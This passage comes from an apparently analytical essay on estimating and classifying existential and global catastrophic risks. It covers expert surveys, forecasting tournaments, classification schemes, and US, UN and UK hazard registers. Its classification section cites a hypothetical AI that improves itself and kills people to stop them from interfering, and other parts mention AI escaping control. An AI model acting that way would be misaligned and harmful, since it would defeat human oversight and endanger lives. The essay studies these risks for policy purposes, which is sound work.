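A shortage of food, water or energy ranked first. None of the top 15 risks was existential. Alien invasion, the singularity and pandemics were all outside the top 15, although Covid-19 emerged less than seven years later. The ranking may be a reasonable guide to where planning would help most, but a low rank does not mean that a hazard is unlikely or harmless.

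Towers Watson collected more than 30,000 votes from risk managers in the insurance industry, who ranked natural catastrophe second. Its consultants had ranked it 26th because they were thinking of something like a supervolcano and saw no way to plan for one. They suspected that the voters had more familiar disasters in mind.

The World Economic Forum has published risk rankings since 2006. No technological risk counted as severe in the first edition. For the 2026 edition, more than 1,300 experts and leaders rated the severity of 33 risks over the next two years and the next ten. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" came 30th over two years but fifth over ten. The category covers almost any harm from AI, so its rise since 2006 is evidence of growing concern about AI in general, but the ranking doesn't give a probability for a flawed superintelligence.

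### Ord's estimates

Toby Ord's figures, published in 2020, are one philosopher's judgement. He put the total chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6, and AI accounts for more than half of that, at 1 in 10. He started from a roughly even chance that AI able to outperform people at almost every task would arrive within the century, so his AI figure implies about a 1 in 5 chance of existential catastrophe if such AI arrives. He warned that his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low.

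The table compares his figures with the two earlier sets. The first column covers extinction, the second an infinite impact and the third an existential catastrophe, which are similar but not identical outcomes.

| Hazard | Oxford survey, 2008 | Global Challenges, 2015 | Ord, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5% | 0–10% | 10% |
| Engineered pathogen | 2% | 0.01% | 3.3% |
| Nanotechnology | 5% for weapons, 0.5% for accidents | 0.01% | Part of a 2% group of other human-made risks |
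| Nuclear war | 1% | 0.005% | 0.1% |
| Natural pandemic | 0.05% | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
| Supervolcano | Not asked | 0.00003% | 0.01% |
| Asteroid | Not asked | 0.00013% | 0.0001% |
| Unknown hazards | No estimate | 0.1% | 3.3% |

The two estimates for asteroids nearly agree, because astronomers can count asteroids and craters. For engineered pathogens, Ord's figure is about 330 times that of Pamlin and Armstrong. The gap is just as large for supervolcanoes, although geologists have a record of how often they erupt. Someone still has to judge whether civilisation would recover from an eruption.

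The three sets of estimates agree more closely on AI, but this is weak support for the numbers. A range of 0–10% rules out very little, and the estimates are not independent. Pamlin and Armstrong used the Oxford survey and list Ord, Sandberg and Drexler as contributors. Armstrong, Ord, Sandberg and Bostrom worked at the same institute.

### Domain experts and trained forecasters

A better test is to ask people with different kinds of expertise and let them argue. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Existential Risks* describes a tournament, held from June to October 2022, for specialists in particular hazards and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The institute rewarded the 169 participants for persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* recounts that in most categories their views did not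 converge, as the institute had hoped they would. The specialists' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, while the superforecasters' was 0.38%.

Both specialists and superforecasters may be biased. People who think a hazard is dangerous are more likely to become specialists in it. Superforecasters do well partly by starting from how often similar events have happened, which helps little when a hazard is unprecedented in kind. Beard and colleagues also note that superforecasters' advantage shrinks on questions about events more than a year away.

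The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 short-term questions settled by mid-2025. On AI, however, the superforecasters did worse. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the specialists had assigned probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the scores that language models went on to achieve in three tests, while the superforecasters had assigned 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%.

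*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites an earlier experiment by Jacob Steinhardt with a similar result. Superforecasters again underestimated AI's test scores by the widest margin, and still did so in the second year. This is weak evidence that their 0.38% is too low, because someone can misjudge how fast AI improves and still be right about whether it will kill everyone.

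The largest recent exercise, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), used only specialists. In it, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that they gave 18 of the 24 more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be over 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. The risks overlap heavily, so the implied chance is lower, but it is still high for a five-year forecast.

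This is partly because the researchers count any loss of more than 100 billion dollars as a catastrophe, while the Future of Humanity Institute's threshold is 100 times higher. They first tried 10 billion, but found that some AI risks already cost more than that every year. They also acknowledge that experts who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

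Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested language models as a substitute for scarce human experts. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project that already uses AI forecasters. These forecasters put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. They also forecast much smaller losses, such as a thousand deaths, so that people can check some of the predictions. People will learn less about superintelligence from those checks if it would do little damage before causing the worst outcome, as the Oxford respondents apparently believed.

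### Whether a poor number is better than none

Tonn and Stiefel (2013) found that none of the existing estimates of human extinction rested on a rigorous method suited to the task. Beard and colleagues rated the available methods for rigour, handling of uncertainty, accessibility to small research groups, and usefulness. These are their ratings for the methods closest to the lists above:

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Usefulness |
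|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Survey of experts | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Structured questioning, such as Delphi | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |

Averaging many opinions cancels errors only if the errors are independent, which is unlikely among people at the same conference. Giving more weight to experts with a good record doesn't help either, because nobody has a record of predicting human extinction.

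Careful questioning can help experts estimate unprecedented risks. Beard and colleagues describe how David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease about a natural disease that kills a billion people. They doubted that it could happen, so he asked for a fundamental reason why not and had them work out what properties such a disease would need. They then gave fairly consistent estimates. One still called it impossible, but now argued that public health measures would always stop such a disease.

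People can still disagree about a risk when they calculate it instead of relying on opinion. Two teams used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from influenza research, and their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

A more radical criticism is that governments should ignore such numbers altogether. Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay from 2024 reposted in 2026, argues that these numbers "launder vague intuitions and fears". It compares them to an announcement that aliens have an 80% chance of landing within ten years, for which readers would ask for evidence. It also argues that a government that restricts people's freedom because of a probability must be able to explain where the probability came from.

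The usual reply is that a government has to decide how much to spend on each hazard, whether or not anyone estimates its probability. Beard and colleagues accept this, and say that setting priorities requires numbers despite the faults they find. Baum (2020), in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, replies to them that researchers should design their analyses to support decisions, and argues that better estimates will need large investments.

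How good a number has to be depends on the decision. Suppose a programme would remove a tenth of the risk from some hazard, and a government values avoiding the catastrophe at 100 trillion dollars, roughly a year of world output. The programme is worth its cost if the probability of the catastrophe is above

cost / (100 trillion × 0.1)

A programme costing 1 billion dollars breaks even if the risk is 0.01%. The specialists' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI are both far higher, so the government could approve the programme without knowing which group is right. A programme costing 100 billion dollars breaks even at 1%, so the decision depends on which group the government believes. For nanotechnology, even the cheaper programme is in doubt, because it would only just break even on Pamlin and Armstrong's estimate but would be worth 500 times its cost on the Oxford median for nanotechnology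 weapons.

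## Classifications by how a catastrophe starts and spreads

Experts in a survey can only score the hazards on its list. A catch-all category makes the list complete but doesn't describe the hazards it covers. Some researchers have therefore tried classifying catastrophes by how they happen instead of by name, because even an unforeseen catastrophe would have to start somewhere, spread somehow and get past whatever might have stopped it.

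### Critical systems, spread and failed prevention

*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin and colleagues, 2018) divides each catastrophe into three components. One is a critical system, meaning any system or process that humanity depends on to survive in its current form. The paper sorts these systems into seven groups, ranging from physical and chemical cycles, through cells, organs and whole organisms, to ecosystems and technology.

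Another component is the mechanism that spreads the damage worldwide, because a failed harvest in one region is not a global catastrophe. Some events are large enough to affect the whole planet directly or through its air and water. Others spread through human networks such as air travel, or through things that copy themselves, such as viruses, computer worms and ideologies. The last component is the failure to prevent or limit the damage. This failure may lie with individuals, groups, institutions or the relations between institutions.

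The table applies this to Avin and colleagues' own example, an asteroid impact, and to a flawed superintelligence, which is not one of their examples. The AI scenario in their paper is a weapon.

| Component | Asteroid impact | Flawed superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Critical system | The food system, which fails without sunlight | Whatever it attacks, such as the electricity supply or the human body |
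| Global spread | Dust in the atmosphere | Copies of its software on computer networks, perhaps followed by something else, such as an engineered virus |
| Failed prevention | Nobody has the technology to deflect the asteroid | Designers give it the wrong goal, their company tests it too little, and no international agreement makes the company wait |

The asteroid is easy to place because its dust always blocks sunlight in the same way. A superintelligence could choose its target, so it belongs in the cell for every system it could attack, and planners can't use the scheme to decide which system to protect.

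The third row is more useful, because an unprecedented hazard may still depend on familiar failures. Avin and colleagues point out that before the Fukushima nuclear accident, the authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry were also supposed to promote it. A government could easily make the same mistake by having one agency both supervise and promote AI companies.

The scheme also shows where one precaution would help against several hazards. An asteroid impact, a volcanic super-eruption and a nuclear war could all block sunlight and cause mass starvation. Ways to produce food without photosynthesis would be useful after any of them, so they may deserve more money than they would seem to if each hazard were studied separately.

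### Searching the empty cells

Avin and colleagues place eight familiar scenarios on a grid of critical systems and spread mechanisms. They suggest looking for "unknown unknowns" in the cells that remain empty.

Suppose a researcher finds that the cell for the food supply and self-copying software is empty. The researcher would then ask whether a computer worm could cause a famine, which it might if it disabled power stations, refrigerated warehouses and ports for long enough. If specialists in farming and computer security found this plausible, the researcher would have a new scenario to study, but the cell could stay empty if they could explain why food would still reach people.

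Cotton-Barratt and colleagues count 45 critical systems in the scheme. With three groups of spread mechanisms and four levels of failed prevention, that makes 45 × 3 × 4 = 540 cells to check, though many are probably empty because the combination makes no sense. Avin and colleagues propose that experts on each system write short summaries for a shared repository. Horizon scanning, a structured search for early signs of change, would keep it up to date.

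They admit that even an exhaustive search could miss something. The method finds new combinations of known parts, so it can't find a hazard that depends on an unknown part.

### Origin, scaling and endgame

In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg consider only human extinction and describe three layers of defence against it. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience keeps enough people alive to recover. They assign each risk to three classes, one for how it gets past each layer.

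Risks outside human control have a natural origin. The rest depend on how many people cause them and what those people know:

| | Nobody involved foresees the harm | They foresee it but don't intend it | They intend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Few people** | Unseen risk, such as a new technology with unexpected effects | Accident risk, such as a pathogen escaping from a laboratory | Malicious risk, such as terrorism |
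| **Many people** | Latent risk, such as burning fossil fuels before anyone knew that they warmed the climate | Commons risk, such as burning them afterwards | Conflict risk, such as war |

The boundary between few and many is somewhere between 100,000 and a million people.

Risks reach a global scale in three ways. A large risk, such as an asteroid, does worldwide damage before anyone can respond. A leverage risk grows enormously in one or a few steps, as when a handful of officials start a nuclear war. A cascading risk grows through many moderate steps.

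Cotton-Barratt and colleagues sort risks into five classes by their final stage, which they call the endgame. A ubiquity risk is present everywhere people could be, a vector risk travels with people, and an agency risk involves someone who deliberately tries to reach everybody. The other two work indirectly. A habitat risk ruins the environment people need, and a capability risk destroys some ability that society needs to survive in the long run.

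The classification's examples include a terrorist group that releases an engineered virus. This is a malicious risk because a small group intends the harm, and a cascading risk because each patient infects a few more. In the endgame it is a vector risk, because people carry the virus with them. To kill everyone directly, the virus would also have to reach submarine crews, disaster shelters and isolated peoples.

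Each class suggests a defence. Governments can combat extremism and restrict dangerous information to stop malicious groups, detect outbreaks early to stop a cascade, and maintain isolated refuges to protect people from a vector. These measures would also work against many viruses that nobody has designed yet.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also classify an AI system that unexpectedly improves itself and kills people to stop them from interfering. They call this an unseen risk because nobody at the time knew of an algorithm that would behave this way. The risk scales by leverage if one improvement to the algorithm sets it off, and it is an agency risk in the endgame.

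"Unseen" is debatable here. A company that built such a system after reading about the danger would have foreseen the harm, so the harm would count as an accident. A hazard can therefore change class because people learn about it, and any named example of an unseen risk is already partly foreseen. The distinction still makes sense for prevention, since engineers can design a failsafe only for an accident they have imagined.

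For the others, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend horizon scanning, cautious rules at institutions that do plausibly risky work, and organizations in which warnings reach decision-makers. These recommendations are vague, but they give more guidance than a catch-all category does.

They also argue that human extinction would be unprecedented, so its cause would probably have some unprecedented feature. But unprecedented things happen all the time, and almost none of them threaten the species. Novelty alone is therefore a poor warning sign, because an event must also be able to get past all three layers of defence to cause extinction.

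### The product of three probabilities

The chance that a particular risk causes extinction is a product:

p = c × g × e

Here *c* is the chance that the risk causes a catastrophe, *g* is the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and *e* is the chance that the global catastrophe then causes extinction.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give no figures, but the Oxford survey's medians for an engineered pandemic can serve as an example. They are 30% for a catastrophe (at least a million deaths), 10% for a global catastrophe (at least a billion) and 2% for extinction. Then *c* is 30%, *g* is 10/30, or one third, and *e* is 2/10, or 20%.

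30% × 1/3 × 20% = 2%

Halving any one of the three factors halves the result:

- Better prevention: 15% × 1/3 × 20% = 1%
- Better response: 30% × 1/6 × 20% = 1%
- Better resilience: 30% × 1/3 × 10% = 1%

Cutting different factors by the same number of percentage points reduces the risk by different amounts. Taking ten points off *c* leaves a 1.3% chance of extinction, while taking ten points off *e* leaves 1%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise looking for the factor that is easiest to halve. For a large asteroid, *g* is close to 100% and hard to change, so the money should go to deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies. With a big enough budget, strengthening all three layers is usually best, because the cheapest improvements to any one layer soon run out.

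For superintelligence, the survey's medians were 10%, 5% and 5%, which makes *g* 50% and *e* 100%. Dividing medians is unreliable, but the result fits the idea of an agency risk, because refuges are much less useful against something that looks for survivors.

The last factor is probably the hardest to estimate for most hazards. *Extinction of the human species*, a literature review, finds it unclear how plausible it is that nuclear war, pandemics or environmental damage could kill everyone. *No Place to Hide?* compares how well different places would withstand seven kinds of catastrophe and finds none resilient to all of them. Australia does well against the widest range, but it would still need to keep trading with other countries.

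The formula also treats the three layers separately, although one event can weaken all of them. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call such an event a risk factor, such as a regional war that makes international cooperation harder. If a war raised each of the three probabilities in the pandemic example by half, the chance of extinction would rise from 2% to 6.75%.

Their real example, on a much smaller scale, is the runway collision on Tenerife, the deadliest accident in aviation history. Flights had been diverted there after a terrorist attack at another airport, and Tenerife's airport became so crowded that planes could not use separate routes for taxiing and take-off.

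More seriously, the formula only counts extinction. Halving *c* would also halve the chance of a pandemic that kills a million people, from 30% to 15%, while halving *e* would not save anyone from a pandemic that stopped short of extinction. A government that cares about its present citizens should therefore favour prevention, even if resilience is somewhat cheaper.

### Vulnerability and exposure

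Liu and colleagues classify vulnerability and exposure, the two factors other than hazard in the disaster researchers' formula. Their four classes depend on how far people are responsible for the vulnerability, and three of them correspond to the legal ideas of omission, negligence and intention.

| Source of the weakness | Vulnerability | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Human existence itself | The body's constant need for food, water and air | Living on a planet with supervolcanoes |
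| Omission, or an indirect effect of society | The lack of a defence against asteroids | Overfishing |
| Negligence, or a direct effect of society | Dependence on a few uniform staple crops | Deforestation |
| Intention | Nuclear missiles that are ready to launch on a warning from fallible sensors | Nuclear weapons kept for deterrence |

Dependence on uniform crops would not appear on a list of hazards, because it is a condition, not an event. If each crop variety had a 1% chance a year of being destroyed by disease, a world that grew only one variety would lose its entire harvest about once a century. If it grew ten varieties in equal amounts and the diseases struck independently, the average loss would still be 1% a year, but almost every loss would be only a tenth of the harvest.

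This is the insurers' problem of accumulation applied to food. Growing more varieties also defends against diseases that nobody has identified, so it is a practical way to prepare for unforeseen hazards.

Liu and colleagues argue that even a minor shock might lead to an existential catastrophe by starting the collapse of a society that was vulnerable enough. They cite historical work on civilizations that seemed stable and then fell quickly. But those collapses were regional and other societies survived them, so they are weak evidence about extinction. Liu and colleagues reply that separate civilizations have since merged into one, which makes a worldwide collapse more plausible but does not show how likely it is.

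A list of vulnerabilities also has no clear end, because almost any feature of society could contribute to some disaster. The scheme includes greeting customs that spread disease, distrust of governments and flaws in widely used computer chips, but has no rule for ranking them.

Some placements are doubtful too. Liu and colleagues list misaligned AI as an intentional vulnerability, although a misaligned system is by definition one whose goals its makers did not intend. It would fit better under negligence.

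### Simulation shutdown in the three schemes

Simulation shutdown is a good test of schemes that are meant to cover everything. On Avin and colleagues' grid, it would fill the row for every critical system, because they would all stop at once. The shutdown would not have to spread, and nobody can say which precaution people had failed to take. The grid is meant for finding weak points, so it doesn't help with this hazard.

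In Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' scheme, a simulation shutdown is clearly a large risk and a ubiquity risk. Its origin would be natural, in their sense, if the shutdown were outside human control, but an accident if our own ancestor simulations caused it.

Once the shutdown began, *g* and *e* would both be 100%, so the formula would reduce to *p* = *c*, and nobody can estimate *c*. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest that settlements on other planets might one day protect humanity from ubiquity risks, but the simulation would contain those planets too.

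Liu and colleagues mention simulation shutdown as a vulnerability that comes with human existence. They accept that vulnerability and exposure hardly matter for hazards this extreme. They describe the class as residual, which in effect makes it a catch-all for things that people can't change.

All three schemes can therefore find at least some place for simulation shutdown. They fail because the placement doesn't lead to any new precaution.

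### Unstated assumptions

Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that research on existential risk often presents moral and empirical assumptions as neutral analysis. They mainly criticise what they call the techno-utopian approach, which they associate with Bostrom and which values a technologically advanced future with vast numbers of happy people. They count the schemes of Avin and Liu among the few alternatives, but object that these schemes offer no new definition of existential risk, that few researchers use them, and that they leave out response risk, the harm that attempts to reduce a risk may cause.

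The moral criticism applies more to Liu and colleagues' scheme than to Avin and colleagues'. Liu and colleagues largely accept Bostrom's definition of the outcomes to avoid, so they also accept his view that permanent technological stagnation would be a disaster. Avin and colleagues assume much less. They start from the claim that everyone can agree global catastrophes are undesirable, and they are concerned with large losses of life.

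Measuring success only by the chance of extinction is a moral choice, even though Cotton-Barratt and colleagues can reply that extinction is easier to agree on than the loss of humanity's "potential". Cremer and Kemp accept that reply, and recommend studying extinction separately from the ethics of the far future.

In their empirical criticism, Cremer and Kemp argue that researchers can distinguish direct from indirect risks only by speculating about how a hazard would kill everyone. They complain that AI often counts as a direct risk although the account of how it would cause extinction is far from complete. This is a fair objection to Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' endgame classes, which depend on such accounts. But their scheme also divides the account into steps, so a critic can accept that an AI system might escape control but reject the claim that it could reach everyone.

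Cremer and Kemp also accuse the field of assuming that dangerous technologies will inevitably arrive, so that researchers rarely consider stopping them. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues do consider it briefly when they suggest that people may want to give up an accident-prone technology for a safer one.

The complaint about response risk is only partly right. Liu and colleagues warn that efforts to reduce one vulnerability may create another. Their example is AI surveillance, which could catch people who try to engineer a pandemic but could also help a totalitarian government find its opponents. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention that travel restrictions during a pandemic might delay research on a treatment. But none of the three schemes has a class for this kind of harm, so someone who filled in the classes without reading the discussion could easily miss it.

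Cremer and Kemp propose deliberative assemblies to give ordinary citizens more say in which risks to accept and which policies to adopt. One objection is that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose approach to risk they recommend, also relies on an unrepresentative group of experts. Their proposal seems strongest where people have to weigh a risk against freedom or prosperity, because experts have no special authority on such trade-offs.

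Greater diversity might also help find unforeseen hazards. Cremer and Kemp cite Hong and Page's finding that a diverse group of problem-solvers can be more accurate than a less diverse group whose members are individually better. Nobody has shown that this holds for predicting extinction, but people with different backgrounds would probably notice different gaps in a grid like Avin and colleagues'.

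The two sides have since moved closer. Kemp and Sandberg both co-wrote *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* with Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, which argues that much of the risk comes from interacting hazards and vulnerabilities that arise within the global system.

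## Government and United Nations hazard lists

When a government puts a hazard on an official list, somebody usually has to plan for it, so officials have more reason than researchers to be strict about what they include. The United States, the United Nations and the United Kingdom have all drawn up lists in recent years, and each made a different decision about AI.

### The hazards that Congress named

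The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the US Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to assess the most serious risks of the next 30 years. Their agencies gave the work to a research centre that RAND, a non-profit institute, runs for the government. The resulting report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), reviews the published research.

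Congress chose the hazards: asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid and severe climate change, and threats from the "use and development of emerging technologies". The last phrase could have covered molecular nanotechnology, but Willis and colleagues narrowed it to AI and synthetic biology, and dealt with synthetic biology under pandemics. They therefore excluded nanotechnology, which Bostrom had ranked first among the bangs in 2002, without rating it. They included supervolcanoes, which Bostrom had left off his list, because the law named them.

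The Act defines a global catastrophic risk as one that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and sets no minimum number of deaths. It limits existential risk to human extinction. Bostrom's definition is broader and would include a permanent world tyranny, which the Act would class only as a global catastrophe.

Willis and colleagues decided that the threshold of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars was not enough by itself. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year and cardiovascular disease more than 20 million, but neither is on these lists, so the threshold seems meant for new or sudden events. It could also miss slow harms, such as a gradual collapse as AI takes over more of a country's critical infrastructure. They also considered damage to ecosystems, to economies and governments, and to people's health and control over their own lives.

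### How RAND rated them

The table condenses the ratings:

| Hazard | Worst consequences | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet | Possible human extinction | Every 100 years for a body 30 metres across, 100,000 years for 300 metres, 10 million years for 3 kilometres | Geological record and observations by astronomers |
| Supervolcano | Severe damage to ecosystems, then deaths and unstable societies | About once in 15,000 years | Clear, but the geological record has gaps |
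| Nuclear war | Billions of deaths, possibly extinction | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Good for direct effects, weaker for indirect ones |
| Climate change | Deaths, disruption and damaged ecosystems | Under 1% for warming of more than 4 °C | Good for temperatures in the near term, weaker for later decades |
| Pandemic | Mass illness and death | No figure | Strong for natural pandemics, little for engineered ones |
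| AI | Makes other catastrophes worse, destabilizes institutions, may leave people powerless | "Deeply uncertain" | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

Supervolcanoes are much easier to assess than AI, although a supereruption would be unprecedented for modern society. Geologists have identified 47 supereruptions, the latest at Taupō in New Zealand 26,000 years ago. Even the smallest supereruption is about 100 times the size of the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines. But Willis and colleagues find no evidence that the mechanism differs from that of ordinary explosive eruptions, so volcanologists can learn about supereruptions by studying smaller eruptions.

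Willis and colleagues call AI risks "entirely novel" and give them no probability. They doubt that even careful questioning of experts would work for such a new risk, and say they would have little confidence in an estimate from any source. Beard and colleagues, by contrast, wanted probability estimates despite the faults in such estimates.

RAND's summary gives no probability range for AI, although the superforecasters' 0.38% and the specialists' 3% were already available. There is a good case for leaving the number out, but the summary is inconsistent, because it includes a range for nuclear war, from negligible to over 80%, that is too wide to be much use. A hurried reader could take the missing AI figure to mean that the risk is small. Willis and colleagues warn against a similar mistake, explaining that low confidence in an estimate does not mean a low probability.

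They also sort the six hazards by precedent, which few other schemes do openly. Asteroids and supervolcanoes are rare natural processes that caused catastrophes in the "distant, prehuman past". Pandemics, climate change and nuclear war come from human activities that are decades or centuries old but are changing. AI is the only hazard in the third class, novel human processes that have not yet caused a catastrophe. "Prehuman" is not quite right for supervolcanoes, since people were alive during both the Taupō eruption and the Toba eruption 74,000 years ago.

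A chart in the assessment plots hazards by how far their consequences would reach and how good the evidence is, much like a grid of reach and precedent with evidence in place of precedent. AI appears twice, once as an "unaligned artificial general intelligence" and once for its effects on existing risks. The distinction is useful because the evidence may be much better for the second. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a pathogen adds to a hazard with a long history.

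Willis and colleagues list precautions despite the lack of a probability. For AI, these include pausing development until safety protocols exist, keeping people in charge of high-risk decisions, and being able to withdraw a system that goes wrong. But they mark response and recovery as "not applicable" because nobody knows what form the disaster would take. By contrast, they know of no credible way to prevent a supervolcano from erupting, but governments could issue warnings, evacuate people and help survivors.

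Willis and colleagues did not rank the hazards by multiplying probability by harm, partly for an ethical reason. If everyone who might ever live counts equally, even a tiny chance of extinction can outweigh almost any present problem. The political scientist Joseph Nye, whom they quote, objected that this amounts to a "dictatorship of future generations over the present one". Willis and colleagues wanted a method that people on both sides of this dispute could accept, which seems sensible for a body that advises an elected government.

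After the assessment, the Act requires FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security to add a strategy for catastrophic incidents to federal emergency plans, test it in a national exercise and revise it afterwards. Willis and colleagues recommend drawing up plans where there is adequate evidence and funding research where there is not. Under that advice, AI could stay on the list for years as a subject of research without ever having an emergency plan. But they also recommend that governments adapt their planning to uncertainties that research cannot resolve, which may well include those about AI.

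### Ten hazards from the UN list, and two more

The UN's effort began with Secretary-General António Guterres's call to "better define and identify the extreme, catastrophic and existential risks that we face" (quoted by UNDRR). Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) responded with a briefing note, *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, in which they looked for hazards that could grow into a global or existential catastrophe if enough people and systems were exposed and vulnerable.

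*Hazards with escalation potential* started from the UN's standard list, which then had 302 hazards. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's summary, only ten of these, or about 3%, had the potential to escalate globally. The ten include geological, biological, technological and social hazards. The selection drew on published research, a survey of experts and further consultations, so it depends partly on the same kind of judgement as the expert rankings. According to UNDRR's summary, the worst hazards can all affect several systems at once and get past the usual ways of responding and coping.

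A flawed superintelligence would fit that description very well, but AI is not one of the ten. Stauffer and colleagues named AI and climate change in addition to the ten, apparently because the standard list had no suitable entry for either. A search can therefore miss a hazard before the experts vote. Scoring only the 302 entries would have left out two of the hazards that Congress had put into law a year earlier.

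Sundaram and Mani, who both co-wrote the note, followed it in 2025 with their review for the UN. UNDRR and the International Science Council revised the standard list in the same year. To be listed, a hazard must be able to affect a community, have a measurable extent, and leave scope for preparation and response. Harm from nanomaterials could meet all three conditions. A flawed superintelligence clearly meets the first, and people can prepare for it at least by trying to prevent it, but none yet exists to measure. Simulation shutdown fails the last condition because no one would be left to respond.

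The conditions make sense for a list that local officials use to plan for floods and epidemics. They are a less suitable starting point for identifying global catastrophes, because the hazards they exclude are likely to be the newest and least understood.

### The British register

The British government keeps a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country and publishes a version called the National Risk Register. The latest edition, *National Risk Register 2026*, came out in July 2026. The government's companion guide, *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register*, puts the total at 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios.

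For each risk, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely ones. They then estimate the chance that it will happen in the next five years, or in the next two years for malicious acts such as terrorism, because these threats can change faster. A flawed superintelligence would be hard to classify as malicious or non-malicious, since its makers would mean no harm but the machine might act like an attacker.

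Likelihood and impact each have a score from 1 to 5. The lowest likelihood score is for anything under 0.2% and the highest for anything over 25%. The impact score combines seven kinds of harm, including deaths, economic damage and loss of essential services. In the UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2025), the limits for deaths are these:

| Score | Deaths |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1–8 |
| 2 | 9–40 |
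| 3 | 41–200 |
| 4 | 201–1,000 |
| 5 | More than 1,000 |

Each upper limit is about five times the one before, so the scale would need about seven more steps to cover the whole British population of nearly 70 million. Without them, an explosion that killed 1,001 people gets the same score for deaths as human extinction. This matters little for emergency services, which would already be doing everything they could, but it means nobody can use the register to compare an ordinary disaster with an existential one.

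The register does include one kind of unknown hazard, a future pandemic from a pathogen that nobody has identified, which the World Health Organization calls "Disease X". Officials give such a pandemic the highest impact score and a 5–25% chance within five years, and assume that up to half the population falls ill. They can make these estimates because pandemics are a familiar class of hazard. Disease X is therefore a catch-all category with a probability and a plan, both of which would be hard to provide for hazards of an unknown kind.

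### AI as a slow-moving risk

The guide's summary of the register has no separate entry for AI. Officials distinguish acute risks, which are distinct events that need an emergency response, from chronic risks, which gradually weaken the economy, security or people's way of life. They class AI, climate change and antibiotic resistance as chronic. The register last included chronic risks in 2020. In the UK Government's 2025 edition, officials explain that leaving them out makes the register more usable for emergency planners, and that long-term problems need policy changes more than an emergency response.

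The UK Government now covers chronic risks in a separate publication, the *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), which includes 26 risks but not nanotechnology. Officials held workshops about possible futures and mapped how one risk might affect another. They did not estimate probabilities, because they consider the usual methods less effective for long-lasting risks that spread through many systems.

The AI entry in the UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* mentions biased decisions, fraud, disinformation, unemployment and an arms race between countries. It also links AI to acute risks, since criminals could use it for cyberattacks and it might help someone design a biological weapon. The entry includes no scenario in which people lose control of an AI system. The analysis also advises organizations running their own workshops not to dwell on "overly utopian or dystopian perspectives", because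 the future will probably be a mixture of good and bad, as the present is. This advice suits a company planning its staffing, but it discourages people from considering the outcomes that existential risk researchers worry about.

Dividing risks into acute and chronic works badly for superintelligence. AI takes years to develop, so it looks like a chronic risk, but a machine that escaped control might do its damage in days. The register leaves AI to an analysis of gradual change, which doesn't fit the sudden version of the hazard.

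In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether the next register would include loss of control over AI. Jarvis, replying for the Cabinet Office in the written answer *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), did not say whether it would, but noted that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has a separate AI risk register that includes such scenarios. The guide to the July edition still describes AI as a chronic risk and does not mention loss of control in its account of the new entries.

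British officials therefore consider loss of control over AI worth a scenario, but emergency planners and businesses would not learn this from the national register they use. Since 2025, the departments responsible for acute risks have also had a published analysis of how AI could worsen those risks, and the guide requires them to show that they have considered such effects. This covers AI as a tool for attackers better than AI as a hazard in its own right.

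### How a horizon removes a hazard

A hazard is more likely to occur at least once over a longer period. The next table shows this with RAND's figures for the British horizon of five years, the American horizon of 30 years, and a century, which existential risk researchers often use. It assumes that a hazard has the same chance of occurring every year.

| Event somewhere on Earth | 5 years | 30 years | 100 years |
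|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid 30 metres across | 4.9% | 26% | 63% |
| Supereruption | 0.03% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Asteroid 300 metres across | 0.005% | 0.03% | 0.1% |
| Asteroid 3 kilometres across | 0.00005% | 0.0003% | 0.001% |

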